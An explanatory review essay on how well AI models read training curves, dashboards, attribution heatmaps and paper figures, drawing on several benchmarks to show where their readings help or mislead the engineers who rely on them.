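In a November 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues test how well language models judge where a training run is heading. Their test, Tea Leaves, uses 682 real runs. It includes 150 pretraining runs, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, 150 fine-tuning runs, and 150 reinforcement learning runs. The other 232 runs were shared by 184 authors on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models, and their logs are much less orderly.

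Each forecaster gets the first 20% of a run and predicts its value at eight later points, from the 30% mark to the end. For each point, it gives a median and a range. Language models also receive the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts of the training code.

The models receive the measurements as numbers in text and never see a picture of the curve. For pretraining and fine-tuning, they get ten measurements, each averaged over 2% of the run. Tea Leaves therefore measures how well the models interpret a training run once they have the values, and provides no evidence on whether they could have read those values from a chart.

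Losses and rewards have different scales, so Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with the simplest possible one, which repeats the last observed value to the end of the run. For each run, they compute

*ρ* = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value

They then take a geometric average *R* of these ratios across runs, giving each type and source of run equal weight, and define the skill score as *S* = 1 − *R*. If repeating the last value is off by 0.20 nats on average and a model's forecast is off by 0.07, then *ρ* is 0.35, and a model that had that ratio on every run would score 0.65. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse than repeating the last value.

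The table gives the best of the 11 language models on each group of runs, and the best method that only extends the curve.

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Claude Opus 5, 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | Claude Opus 5, 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Shared on Hugging Face | Claude Opus 5, 0.31 | 0.07 |

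On pretraining and fine-tuning combined, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, meaning its error was 34% of the simple forecast's. LC-PFN, a small network trained on artificial learning curves, scored 0.62 (38%) without any information about the experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage was modest for a much more expensive model. On reinforcement learning rewards, the best language model's error was about a third lower than the best curve fitter's. Performance didn't always carry over between the two, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first place on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning.

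The language models' advantage was greater when they saw less of the run. On a subset of the questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.51 to 0.54 after seeing 10% of a run, while LC-PFN scored 0.18. Sparse logging made every method perform worse. The Hugging Face runs had about 7 logged values in each 2% of the run, compared with 59 in the denser logs. Zhao and colleagues measured the lowest error a smooth curve could achieve with hindsight on each set of runs. When they thinned the denser logs to match the Hugging Face runs, they reproduced 95% of the gap between the two sets.

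Some of the language models' skill came from information that a screenshot of the run's chart would leave out, namely the run's description and code and the curves of past runs. The description and code raised Claude Opus 5's score on rewards from 0.33 to 0.43, and cut its error by about a third on runs whose observed part was mostly warmup. On loss curves, the same text helped some models and hurt others. Past runs helped more consistently. Adding the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%.

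Tools made little difference on Tea Leaves, although they had changed scores greatly on Chartography. When the two leading models could run code and open the run's files, their scores changed by at most 0.11, even with literature search added, and each forecast cost 2 to 18 times as much. The models already had the logged values, and more computation couldn't supply information missing from the log.

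Predicting which of two runs will end better can also require more than their early loss curves. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. Given the early curves and a description of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed in this change. Picking the run that was ahead at the time was right in 46% of these pairs, so a model that only reported correctly which curve was lower would have done no better than chance.

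### Predicting failure

Zhao and colleagues also took 100 runs that eventually failed and 200 similar healthy ones, and asked forecasters to tell them apart before the failure. When the failure was 2% of the run's length away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the failing run as riskier than the healthy one in 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. At 10% away, the language models did so in 61% to 67% of pairs. LC-PFN was at chance throughout.

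A more realistic version of the test checked each run repeatedly as it progressed and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best general method, a set of decision trees using simple statistics of the curve, caught 41% of the failures, while language models given all the text caught 36%. One rule did better, but it relied on a quantity that the researchers had also used to label 38 of the failures, so the labelling partly guaranteed its success.

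Suppose a lab starts 100 runs and five of them will fail. The best method would catch two of the five and raise 19 false alarms. If an automated system stopped every run that triggered an alarm, it would stop about nine healthy runs for each failing one.

Recognising a failure that is already on the chart, such as a loss that has climbed back to 10, should be much easier than making these predictions. But an engineer who reads "None of the panels shows instability" may conclude that the run is safe to leave alone for another night, and even models that had the exact numbers, the settings and the code couldn't reliably support that conclusion.

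### Finding anomalies in a plot

No published study appears to have tested how well multimodal models read pictures of training curves. The closest evidence comes from anomaly detection, the task of finding parts of a time series that depart from its usual pattern. Operators of websites and factories do this with measurements such as server load, and several groups have tried giving plots of such data to multimodal models.

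In the basic method, software draws the series as a line graph with labelled ticks, and the model returns the start and end of every unusual stretch. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (He, Alnegheimish and Reimherr, 2025) explains that a single plot of a long series compresses the detail, so the model misses short anomalies or can't tell where they begin. Splitting the series into short windows preserves the detail but hides the overall pattern, which the model needs to distinguish an unusual rise from a daily one. Splitting is also expensive, since a series of 1,000 steps might need 20 images and about 20,000 tokens.

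Their solution uses two stages. First, software cuts the series into overlapping windows and draws each on the same vertical scale, with one pixel column per time step. It then uses a small vision encoder to help flag image patches unlike anything in the other windows. Second, GPT-4o receives one plot of the whole series with a list of the flagged stretches. It confirms or rejects each stretch, adds any that the first stage missed, and rates its confidence from 1 to 3. The system discards everything rated 1. The engineer could similarly have a script search the raw log for odd stretches and a reader model judge them against the whole curve.

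Whether a model does better with the picture or with the numbers depends on the anomaly. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, gave models from 2024 the same series as text, as an image or as both. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged places that are real anomalies) and recall (the share of real anomalies flagged):

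F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A one-step loss spike is an anomaly at a single point. On anomalies of this kind, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 5.7 to 2.6 out of 100 when it was given the data as an image instead of text, though its score on broader anomalies rose from 12.0 to 29.9. No model scored above 4.1 on single-point anomalies in images, while conventional detection software did far better. The models may have seen some of these anomalies but misplaced them, since they had to locate each one in a series of 400 points.

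Images did prevent one type of failure. Given the numbers as text, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced ungrounded answers in all 100 cases that Xu and colleagues counted, such as a list that ran 0, 1, 2 and so on until it hit the length limit. They never did this when given images. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to the length of the text. Tea Leaves condenses most runs to ten averages, and the strongest models it tested handled text well.

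Wang, Pei and colleagues similarly compared one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before and after training it on 10,000 artificial examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Anomaly | Text, untrained | Image, untrained | Text, trained | Image, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 1.9 | 55.6 | 82.9 | 87.4 |
| Sudden change of level | 1.6 | 57.8 | 87.6 | 90.8 |
| Change of rhythm | 0.0 | 45.4 | 55.4 | 63.5 |
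| Change of trend | 5.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 26.5 |

Here models did better with images than with text, even for spikes. That doesn't necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues, because many of these spikes last for several points, and a model gets credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any part of it. Training removed most of the difference between text and images for spikes and changes in level, but changes in trend stayed hard in both forms. A slow upward drift in answer length in the engineer's figure would be a change in trend.

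Wang and colleagues also tried adding a second panel that showed the frequencies in the signal. After training, the plain line chart worked better than the combined image. The model's descriptions of the combined images focused on features such as axis labels instead of the shape of the line. This result comes from one small model, but it is another reason to send the engineer's six panels one at a time.

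The most recent of these tests shows how often models raise false alarms. In *Tiny but Trusted*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2026) plotted 740 series containing 759 anomalies and counted a flag as correct if it overlapped a real anomaly at all.

| Method | Anomalies found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 242 | 837 | 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 442 | 1,128 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 517 | 1,784 | 33.8 |
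| He and colleagues' two-stage method | 435 | 642 | 47.4 |
| Isolation Forest, on the numbers | 362 | 378 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 576 | 223 | 73.9 |

Isolation Forest, a simple statistical method from 2008, slightly outperformed the two-stage method. He et al. had reported a clear lead for the two-stage method over conventional methods on other data, so results in this field seem to depend a lot on the test. The large general models tested are also not the strongest available now.

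The trained model did best by a wide margin, but its training data came from the same four public collections as the test series. On a separate test, its F1 lead over the best competitor shrank to about 13 points. It was also much better at detecting anomalies than at marking where they began and ended, scoring only about 25% on how closely its flagged stretches matched the real ones.

Zhou and colleagues note that "anomaly" means different things in different fields, and that brief spikes may be normal in noisy data. A general model has no information about what is normal for the engineer's runs unless someone provides it. The prompt could include last week's figure and a sentence such as "Reward normally varies by 0.05 between neighbouring points."

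### Filters and hidden views

Dashboards add another problem, because the screen shows only part of the data. *WidgetVA* (2026), which describes a system for analysing data with agents, notes that important evidence often stays hidden until someone applies a filter, opens a more detailed view or hovers over a mark.

Suppose the engineer's dashboard opens with a filter that shows only finished runs. If a model reports that "The loss falls steadily in every run," it describes the visible lines correctly but misses a run that crashed. Reading values more accurately wouldn't prevent this mistake. The model has to notice the filter, decide to change it, find the control and click it.

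*DashboardQA*, by Kartha, Masry and colleagues (2025), was the first test of whether agents can use interactive dashboards. It has 405 questions about 112 public dashboards made with Tableau, a commercial charting program. Most questions require setting filters or switching tabs to reach two or three views. The best agent in August 2025, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 38.69% of the questions correctly.

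That agent received a text description of the buttons and menus along with each screenshot. With screenshots alone, the same model scored 11.86%. GPT-4o scored 11.50% from screenshots, but 33.09% when a separate small model translated its planned actions into screen positions. So a large share of the failures happened because the model couldn't click the right thing.

Kartha and colleagues also examined 20 runs in which an agent had failed or run out of steps. Some agents forgot which menu items they had selected and repeated them until they reached the 25-step limit. One remembered the wrong year from an earlier view. Others took a screenshot before the dashboard had finished updating and carried the old values forward. In one case, the agent misread a chart with several lines. Outdated screenshots are a particular problem for an overseer, because the model may have read the picture correctly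 but attached the result to the wrong filter setting.

Newer tests separate these abilities more carefully. *DashAct* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tested nine models on 348 questions about real dashboards, which the models saw only as screenshots. People had recorded the key steps for each question, such as choosing a region in a menu. The table shows how many of those steps each model took when working alone, how many questions it answered correctly, and how often it clicked the right place when told what to click.

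| Model | Key steps taken | Correct answers | Right place when told the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.9% | 51.7% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.1% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 17.8% | 14.1% | 3.7% |

GPT-5's low score is weak evidence of how well it understands a dashboard. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct history up to a given point, it chose the right type of action 72.3% of the time, about as often as the other two models. Its problem was turning a target into a position on the screen. Cropping the image to the relevant panel raised its hit rate from 3.7% to 37.7%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 75.2% to 62.0%.

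The better models had trouble at several stages. Even when given the correct history and screen, Claude Sonnet 5 chose both the right action and the right place for it only 49.8% of the time. Marks on a chart were harder to hit than buttons and menus. Across the models, the share of correct answers dropped sharply when a question needed two key steps instead of one.

*ChartAct*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), isolates the effect of the surrounding page by showing each chart twice, once on an empty page and once among the titles, figures and other components of a made-up dashboard. Its 1,440 questions are about interactive charts, and the answers appear only after some action, usually hovering over a mark.

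| Model | Chart alone | Same chart on a dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 54.7% | 23.8% |

Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus answered every question in both settings, so their drops of 19 and 31 points must come from the page around the chart. The drops for the other three models are less certain because they answered only 300 questions in each setting, and the two sets differed. By May 2026, the best model had little trouble with the surrounding page.

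Huang and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds: answering from the first screenshot without touching the chart, hovering over a neighbouring mark, and working with the wrong component of the page. In one example, the question asked for the underlying value of a pie slice, but most models gave its visible share, 52.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 hovered over the slice and found the value, 4,500.

Hovering largely removes the need to estimate values from the chart, because the dashboard prints the exact number beside the cursor. But it also makes it harder to detect when a model has chosen the wrong mark. In another example, a model that had to read the bars at A0 did so correctly on the empty page, but on the dashboard it hovered over A1 and reported those values. An overseer who looked for those values on the chart would find them, just as when a model reads last week's line.

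An overseer can guard against these errors by asking for the state of the dashboard along with each claim. *Agentic Dashboards* (2026) proposes a design in which every view includes a record of its data, method, assumptions and checks. A useful record for the engineer would list the active filters, the number of runs shown out of the total, the range of steps and the smoothing setting. "The loss falls steadily in every run" then becomes "The loss falls steadily in all 11 finished runs, out of 12, with smoothing at 0.99", and the engineer knows to ask about the twelfth run and look at the raw lines.

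## Attribution heatmaps

Attribution heatmaps are coloured overlays intended to mark the parts of an input that influenced a model's output. Developers use them because loss curves and dashboards show how well a model is learning, but not which parts of its input it relies on. Suppose the engineer's company also runs a filter that blocks uploaded photos of weapons. The filter blocks a photo of a rifle lying in a field, with a gun shop's watermark in one corner. If the filter reacted to the watermark, it may miss rifles in other photos and block the shop's pictures of boots. The engineer makes a heatmap and asks a reader model to describe it, and the model replies, "The filter focused on the rifle."

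That sentence claims both that the heatmap is hottest on the rifle and that the heatmap reflects what the filter computed. Either claim can be true without the other. Researchers have studied the second kind of claim since at least 2018, but there is much less evidence on how well models read heatmaps.

### How a heatmap is made

Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on image classifiers whose last layers consist of many channels. Each channel is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM first measures how much the score for a class would change if a channel's values rose slightly. The average of these gradients over the grid is the channel's weight:

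*w*ₖ = average of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ over all positions

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Here *y* is the filter's score for "weapon" and *A*ₖ is the grid for channel *k*. Related methods use the same weighted sum but calculate the weights differently, as Zhao, Li and colleagues explain in *TextCAM* (2025).

Say the filter has only three channels and a grid of four positions:

| Position | Long thin shape (weight 0.5) | Printed text (weight 1.0) | Grass (weight −0.4) | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
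|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, upper left | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Rifle, upper right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Grass, lower left | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Watermark, lower right | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The watermark counts for more than the rifle, so the reader model's sentence is wrong. A real classifier such as ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last layer, but its grid is still only 7×7 for a standard 224-pixel image. Software stretches this grid over the photo and smooths the boundaries between cells, so a patch of red can look far more precise than the calculation behind it.

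Before colouring the map, the software usually divides every value by the largest one. The watermark becomes 1.0 and the rifle 0.57, so on a blue-to-red scale the watermark is red and the rifle is between green and yellow. The map would look the same if every original value were a hundred times smaller, so red in one photo doesn't mean the same amount of influence as red in another.

Grad-CAM discards negative values, but some other methods keep them, and the colour scale then matters more. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows such maps both with absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative values. In the example, absolute values would make the upper patch of grass (−2.0) as bright as the rifle (2.0), although the grass lowered the weapon score and the rifle raised it.

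### Whether the heatmap reflects the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether popular heatmap methods depended on the examined model at all. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made new heatmaps as they went. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so the heatmap should change a lot. They then shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should look different from those of one trained on the correct labels.

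Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", even if it doesn't depend on the network.

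Adebayo and colleagues got a more complicated result for integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline image, often plain black, and brightens it in steps until it becomes the real one. It averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of a pixel = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient

With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a value of zero, whatever the network has learned. A white digit on a black background therefore remains recognisable in the heatmap even if the network was trained on shuffled labels. Randomising the weights of another network scrambled the signs of the values in its heatmaps, but the shape of a bird was still visible. Displaying absolute values hides the scrambled signs, so whether a viewer can notice the problem can depend on the colour scale.

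Measuring how much a heatmap has changed is also hard. By one measure of image similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of this research, notes that randomisation changed the numbers for some methods while the pictures looked much the same.

Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. A heatmap can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong region. A more demanding test, remove-and-retrain, deletes the pixels a method ranks highest in each training image and trains a new classifier on what is left. If those pixels carried the information needed for classification, accuracy should fall sharply. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020)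 describes two methods that pass both this test and the random-weights check, so heatmaps can be made to depend reliably on the model.

Researchers often score heatmaps by how well they overlap with the main object in the photo. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) classes this as a measure of plausibility and contrasts it with tests that delete or insert regions and record how the output changes. The difference matters when an overseer needs to catch a model relying on the wrong feature. If the weapon filter relies on the watermark, an accurate heatmap will score much worse on overlap than an outline of the rifle made without reference to the filter.

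Heatmaps are harder to interpret when the model generates text. Each word depends on the image and on the words before it, so researchers have to choose which word to explain. *SurgXBench* (2025), a test on surgical images, applies Grad-CAM to the score of a single token and warns that the result may show where the model focuses but doesn't fully capture its reasoning. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) uses a newer method that estimates the influence of the earlier words and subtracts it.

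An engineer could use such heatmaps on the reader model itself to check whether it looked at this run's line or last week's, but they would be hard to interpret. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, made heatmaps for small open models answering questions about charts. The models often focused on the relevant parts of a chart, but each layer and each word of the question produced a different heatmap, and Dong and Crisan concede that interpreting them can be "more of an art than a science". Because there are dozens of layers, an engineer could probably find a heatmap to support either line. This July, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, still described how models interpret charts as an open problem.

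### Systems that put heatmaps into words

Several systems give heatmaps to a multimodal model and ask it to explain them. An early example, *LangXAI* (Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-4 Vision a photo, its heatmap, the examined model's prediction and the correct label. To test the system, the researchers had one expert write explanations for five samples from each of three tasks, then used software to measure how similar GPT-4 Vision's explanations were to the expert's. On the measure the researchers trusted most, the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 out of 1.

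Those scores are weak evidence of whether GPT-4 Vision read the heatmaps correctly. "The model focused on the rifle" and "The model focused on the watermark" differ by only one word, so a measure of text similarity may rate them as close. GPT-4 Vision also had the prediction and the correct label, which would often be enough to write a plausible explanation without using the heatmap.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, had people check the descriptions. They also tried replacing the coloured overlay with a masked photo, which leaves the important regions visible and blacks out the rest. For each pixel with heatmap value *v*, the visible share of its brightness is

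1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*v* − *β*)))

where *β* is the cut-off and *α* sets how abrupt it is. A reader model then judged from 0 to 5 how well the visible region supported the examined model's prediction, and explained its score.

The researchers scored 200 images themselves and compared their scores with the models'. They also read the models' texts and rejected any that contained false information, didn't match the predicted object or contradicted the score.

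| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable texts, coloured overlay | 54.2% | 75.6% |
| Acceptable texts, masked photo | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with people's scores, coloured overlay | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with people's scores, masked photo | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The correlation between one person's scores and another's was 0.71, so the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Both models are old, and the people who judged the texts had designed the system. Still, few studies have checked such descriptions against the heatmaps, and in this one the judges found between a quarter and almost half of the texts based on overlays unacceptable.

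Raising the cut-off *β* from 0.4 to 0.6 increased Gemini's correlation with people from 0.50 to 0.64. In the engineer's photo, with *α* at 25 and *β* at 0.4, the rifle (0.57) keeps 99% of its brightness, and the reader model sees both the rifle and the watermark. With *β* at 0.7, the rifle keeps 4%, and only the watermark is visible. So a reader model could describe each picture perfectly and still give the engineer two different accounts of the same filter.

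Nguyen, Pham and colleagues also tested whether the system could detect a known flaw. They trained 31 models to tell cats from dogs, some on data where every cat photo had a red dot in the corner. For each model, they measured the share of images with a wrong prediction or a low heatmap score. This share tended to be higher for the models trained with the dot (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.70). This is encouraging because the dot lies away from the animal. But the result doesn't show whether the reader model ever mentioned the dot, which an engineer would need to know about to fix the training data.

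Other systems never show the heatmap to a language model. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) turned heatmaps of brain scans into outlines, looked up which brain regions each outline covered, and had language models write a medical report from that list. Their best heatmap method had an average intersection over union of 0.259 with the true tumours. This measure divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover together. If the outline and the tumour were the same size, a score of 0.259 would mean that only about 41% of the outline lay on the tumour.

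Even that figure is too favourable, because the researchers chose the threshold for each outline by comparing it with the tumour's true outline, which nobody would have for a new patient. The list then gives the percentage of the outline in each brain region, which makes a rough outline look like a precise measurement. The researchers assessed the reports for variety of vocabulary, readability and coherence, none of which would detect a report that named the wrong part of the brain.

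TextCAM gets its words from the examined model's channels. For each channel, it finds the images that activate the channel most and least, and uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors, to work out what distinguishes them. It then combines the channels using the same weights as the heatmap and picks the words that best fit the result. The words can reveal differences that heatmaps miss. In one demonstration, a shape classifier and a colour classifier had almost identical heatmaps for a red ball, but TextCAM gave "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier.

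On 100 computer-generated images per classifier, TextCAM chose the right word from a list of six every time. However, the right word was always the same as the correct label, so a program that repeated an accurate classifier's answer would also have scored 100%. A second, more informative experiment in *TextCAM* used a classifier that had learned to use colour as a shortcut for shape. Suppressing 175 channels associated with colour raised its accuracy on balanced images from 75.7% to 84.3%. The heatmaps barely changed, while TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes. So a heatmap can stay nearly the same when a model starts using different evidence from the same place. The main experiments didn't test whether people found the words accurate or useful.

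### Describing the expected object

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) comes closest to directly testing heatmap reading. Ferrando and colleagues studied features, which are directions in a vision encoder's internal vectors that respond to particular visual patterns. They showed a multimodal model the five images that activated a feature most and asked it to describe what the feature represents. One version of the images used a heatmap to mark where the feature was active, and the other blacked out everything outside the active areas.

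They compared these descriptions with a method that uses no photos. It adds the feature to the encoder's vectors for a blank white image and prompts the language model to describe the image. For one feature, the model described a cluster of thin branches with dark berries, while the description based on photos was a bird perched on a branch. The photos contained birds, and the model seems to have described the most noticeable object in them.

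Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' scores differed most, and counted how often a model described a background feature as an animal. With heatmaps, InternVL3 did this for 41.7% of features and Gemma 3 for 47.7%. With the rest of the image blacked out, the figures were 6.3% and 7.7%. These percentages shouldn't be taken as typical error rates, because the researchers selected features with large disagreements. A model also sorted the descriptions into categories, and the count printed for Gemma 3's heatmaps corresponds to 41.7%, not 47.7%.

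Blacking out the surroundings can also make the descriptions worse. In a test on all the features, an image generator drew pictures from each description, and the researchers checked whether the feature responded to them more than to random photos. Gemma 3's features did so 79% of the time with descriptions based on heatmaps and 72% with those based on masked images. For InternVL3 there was almost no difference. A patch of brown texture may be easier to identify as bark if the rest of the tree is visible, so sending a reader model both the heatmap and the masked image probably makes sense.

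### Reading the colour scale

A reader model may also find the right region but misjudge how strongly the heatmap marks it. The best evidence comes from thermal images, which use colour to show temperature. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on tasks that included reading the colour bar beside the image and giving the temperature at a point marked with an arrow or circle.

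Most recent models read the highest and lowest values on the colour bar almost perfectly, though the small InternVL3-8B sometimes dropped the decimal point, reading 33.5 as 335. Matching a colour in the image to the bar was harder. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 1.86 °C on average at the marked points, compared with 2.73 °C for people, 3.26 °C for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.63 °C for InternVL3-38B. Some weaker models occasionally ignored the colours and answered 37 °C, normal body temperature, when asked about a part of the body.

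Engineers usually want to compare regions of an attribution heatmap rather than read off values. In a similar task, the models had to compare the temperature of the same body part in two people. People were right 84% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 74%, and the best open model 61%, which is not far above chance.

Attribution heatmaps may be harder to read than thermal images. They often come without a colour bar, and their colours mix with the photo underneath. Half-transparent red over green grass, for example, looks brown, which isn't on the colour scale. Thermal images don't have this mixing problem because there is no photo under the colours.

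### A test with known regions

No published test seems to measure whether models can correctly name the hot region in an attribution heatmap when its location is known. Such a test would be fairly easy to build. A script could draw the heatmaps on photos in which people have already outlined the objects, so the test wouldn't rely on an attribution method. Each photo would appear several times, with a hot region of the same size on the main object, a second object, a patch of background or a corner. Some versions would have no clear hot region, and the model should report that.

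The reader models would describe each heatmap in their own words before choosing from a list. Half the prompts would include the examined model's prediction, to test whether the label "rifle" makes a reader model more likely to report heat on the rifle. The testers would also vary the colour scale and transparency, and use a plain outline around the same region as a control. If a reader model could name the corner when it was outlined but not when it was red, the problem would be in reading the heatmap. With 400 photos in each condition, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

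A test of heatmap reading needs to include heatmaps that are hottest away from the main object, and should report their scores separately from the rest. If 90% of a team's heatmaps are hottest on the main object, a reader model that always names the main object would be right 90% of the time without looking at the colours, but would miss every case in which the examined model used something else.

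Researchers could test both claims in the reader model's sentence together by using classifiers with a planted shortcut, like the red dot. They would first remove the dot from the photos to confirm that the classifier's answers depend on it, then check whether the heatmap marks the dot and whether the description mentions it. If the description left the dot out, they could tell whether the heatmap had failed to mark it or the reader model had missed it.

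The engineer can avoid much of this uncertainty because the script that draws the heatmap has the underlying numbers. Given outlines of the rifle and the watermark, the script can calculate that 64% of the heat lies on the watermark and 36% on the rifle, so no model has to estimate this from the colours. The engineer can then cover the watermark and run the filter again. Covering any part of a photo makes it look unusual, which could itself change the score, so the engineer should run a separate test with an equally large patch of grass covered instead. If the weapon score drops sharply only when the watermark is covered, the filter was relying on the watermark.

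## Checking a claim against a figure without being told to

So far, the engineer has chosen which chart to ask about. Now suppose another team sends the engineer a 40-page report on an upload filter, with 15 figures. According to the summary, the filter blocks at least 95% of attacks in every category, but a bar chart on page 31 shows one category at 60%.

If the engineer asks what the chart shows, the reader model only has to describe a figure. It can list every bar correctly without connecting the short one to the summary. If the engineer pastes in the sentence and the chart and asks whether they match, the model has to verify a stated claim. If the engineer uploads the report and asks for a review, the model has to find the conflict through unprompted checking, which means comparing a figure with a claim without being told which figure or claim to examine.

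Overseers need unprompted checking because they seldom know in advance which claim is wrong. An engineer who already suspected the chart on page 31 could turn to it and see the short bar in seconds. Such conflicts are also fairly common. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers had flagged at least one mismatch between text, figures, tables or equations in 17.0% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, and reviewers presumably missed others.

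When an AI system wrote a paper, comparing the paper's figures with its text may be one of the few checks an outsider can make. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. The code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

### Tests that supply the claim

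Most tests in this area measure whether a model can verify a stated claim. *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) is built from 505 sentences that each cite a figure, drawn from papers in physics, chemistry and biology. People edited each sentence to contradict its figure, for example by changing "high concentration" to "low concentration". The researchers also paired each original sentence with an unrelated figure from the same paper. A model was given a claim, a figure and its caption, and had to decide whether the figure supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it.

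OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did best, with an average F1 score of 0.72 out of 1. Most models tended to agree with the claim. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it recognised 86% of the supported claims but only 25% of the contradicted ones, and even o3 caught only 61% of the contradictions. For oversight, missing a contradiction is worse than wrongly reporting one, because the overseer will take the miss as confirmation.

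In a sample of 101 cases, the models improved when told which panel mattered, and improved further when given only that panel. Having them find the panel themselves before judging the claim gave no such benefit. The models therefore had trouble finding the evidence even within a single figure.

*SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,000 claims about computer science papers, about half of them false. The best model, o4-mini, judged 77.7% correctly, while two experts averaged 93.8% on a sample of 40 claims. Here too, the researchers had done much of the searching, since a typical claim came with fewer than 600 words of text, one chart and sometimes a table. The prompt also told the model to be skeptical and to treat a claim as wrong if any evidence was missing or ambiguous.

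Newer tests mostly follow the same pattern. *M2-Verify* (2026) has 469,000 examples from 16 fields, and *SciClaimEval* (2026) combines real claims with altered evidence. In *THEMIS* (2026), a test on fraud in scientific papers, one prompt gives the model a figure and its text and lists the kinds of conflict to look for.

PRISMM-Bench gives the model less help, but still tells it that something is wrong. Selch and colleagues collected 384 inconsistencies that reviewers had flagged in 353 conference submissions, and checked each one by hand. The main question is "What is the inconsistency in these parts of a scientific paper?", with four possible answers. Other questions ask how to fix the inconsistency or which two elements conflict. Across all the questions, the average accuracy of the 21 models ranged from 27.8% to 53.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

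Scores on the main question fell as the models had to search more of the paper:

| Model | Relevant excerpts | Whole page | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% |

Part of the drop for whole papers may be because the pages were harder to read. The researchers combined them into five large images, which software may then have shrunk.

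In an early version, the wording of the answer options also gave clues to the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper. Rewriting the options in a uniform, structured format cut this to 34.0%, and the scores in the table come from the rewritten version. Eight researchers who answered a sample of the questions in ordinary language scored 77.5% with the excerpts, 65.0% with the whole paper and 27.5% without the paper, so they got almost nothing from the wording of the options.

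### Reviews of whole papers

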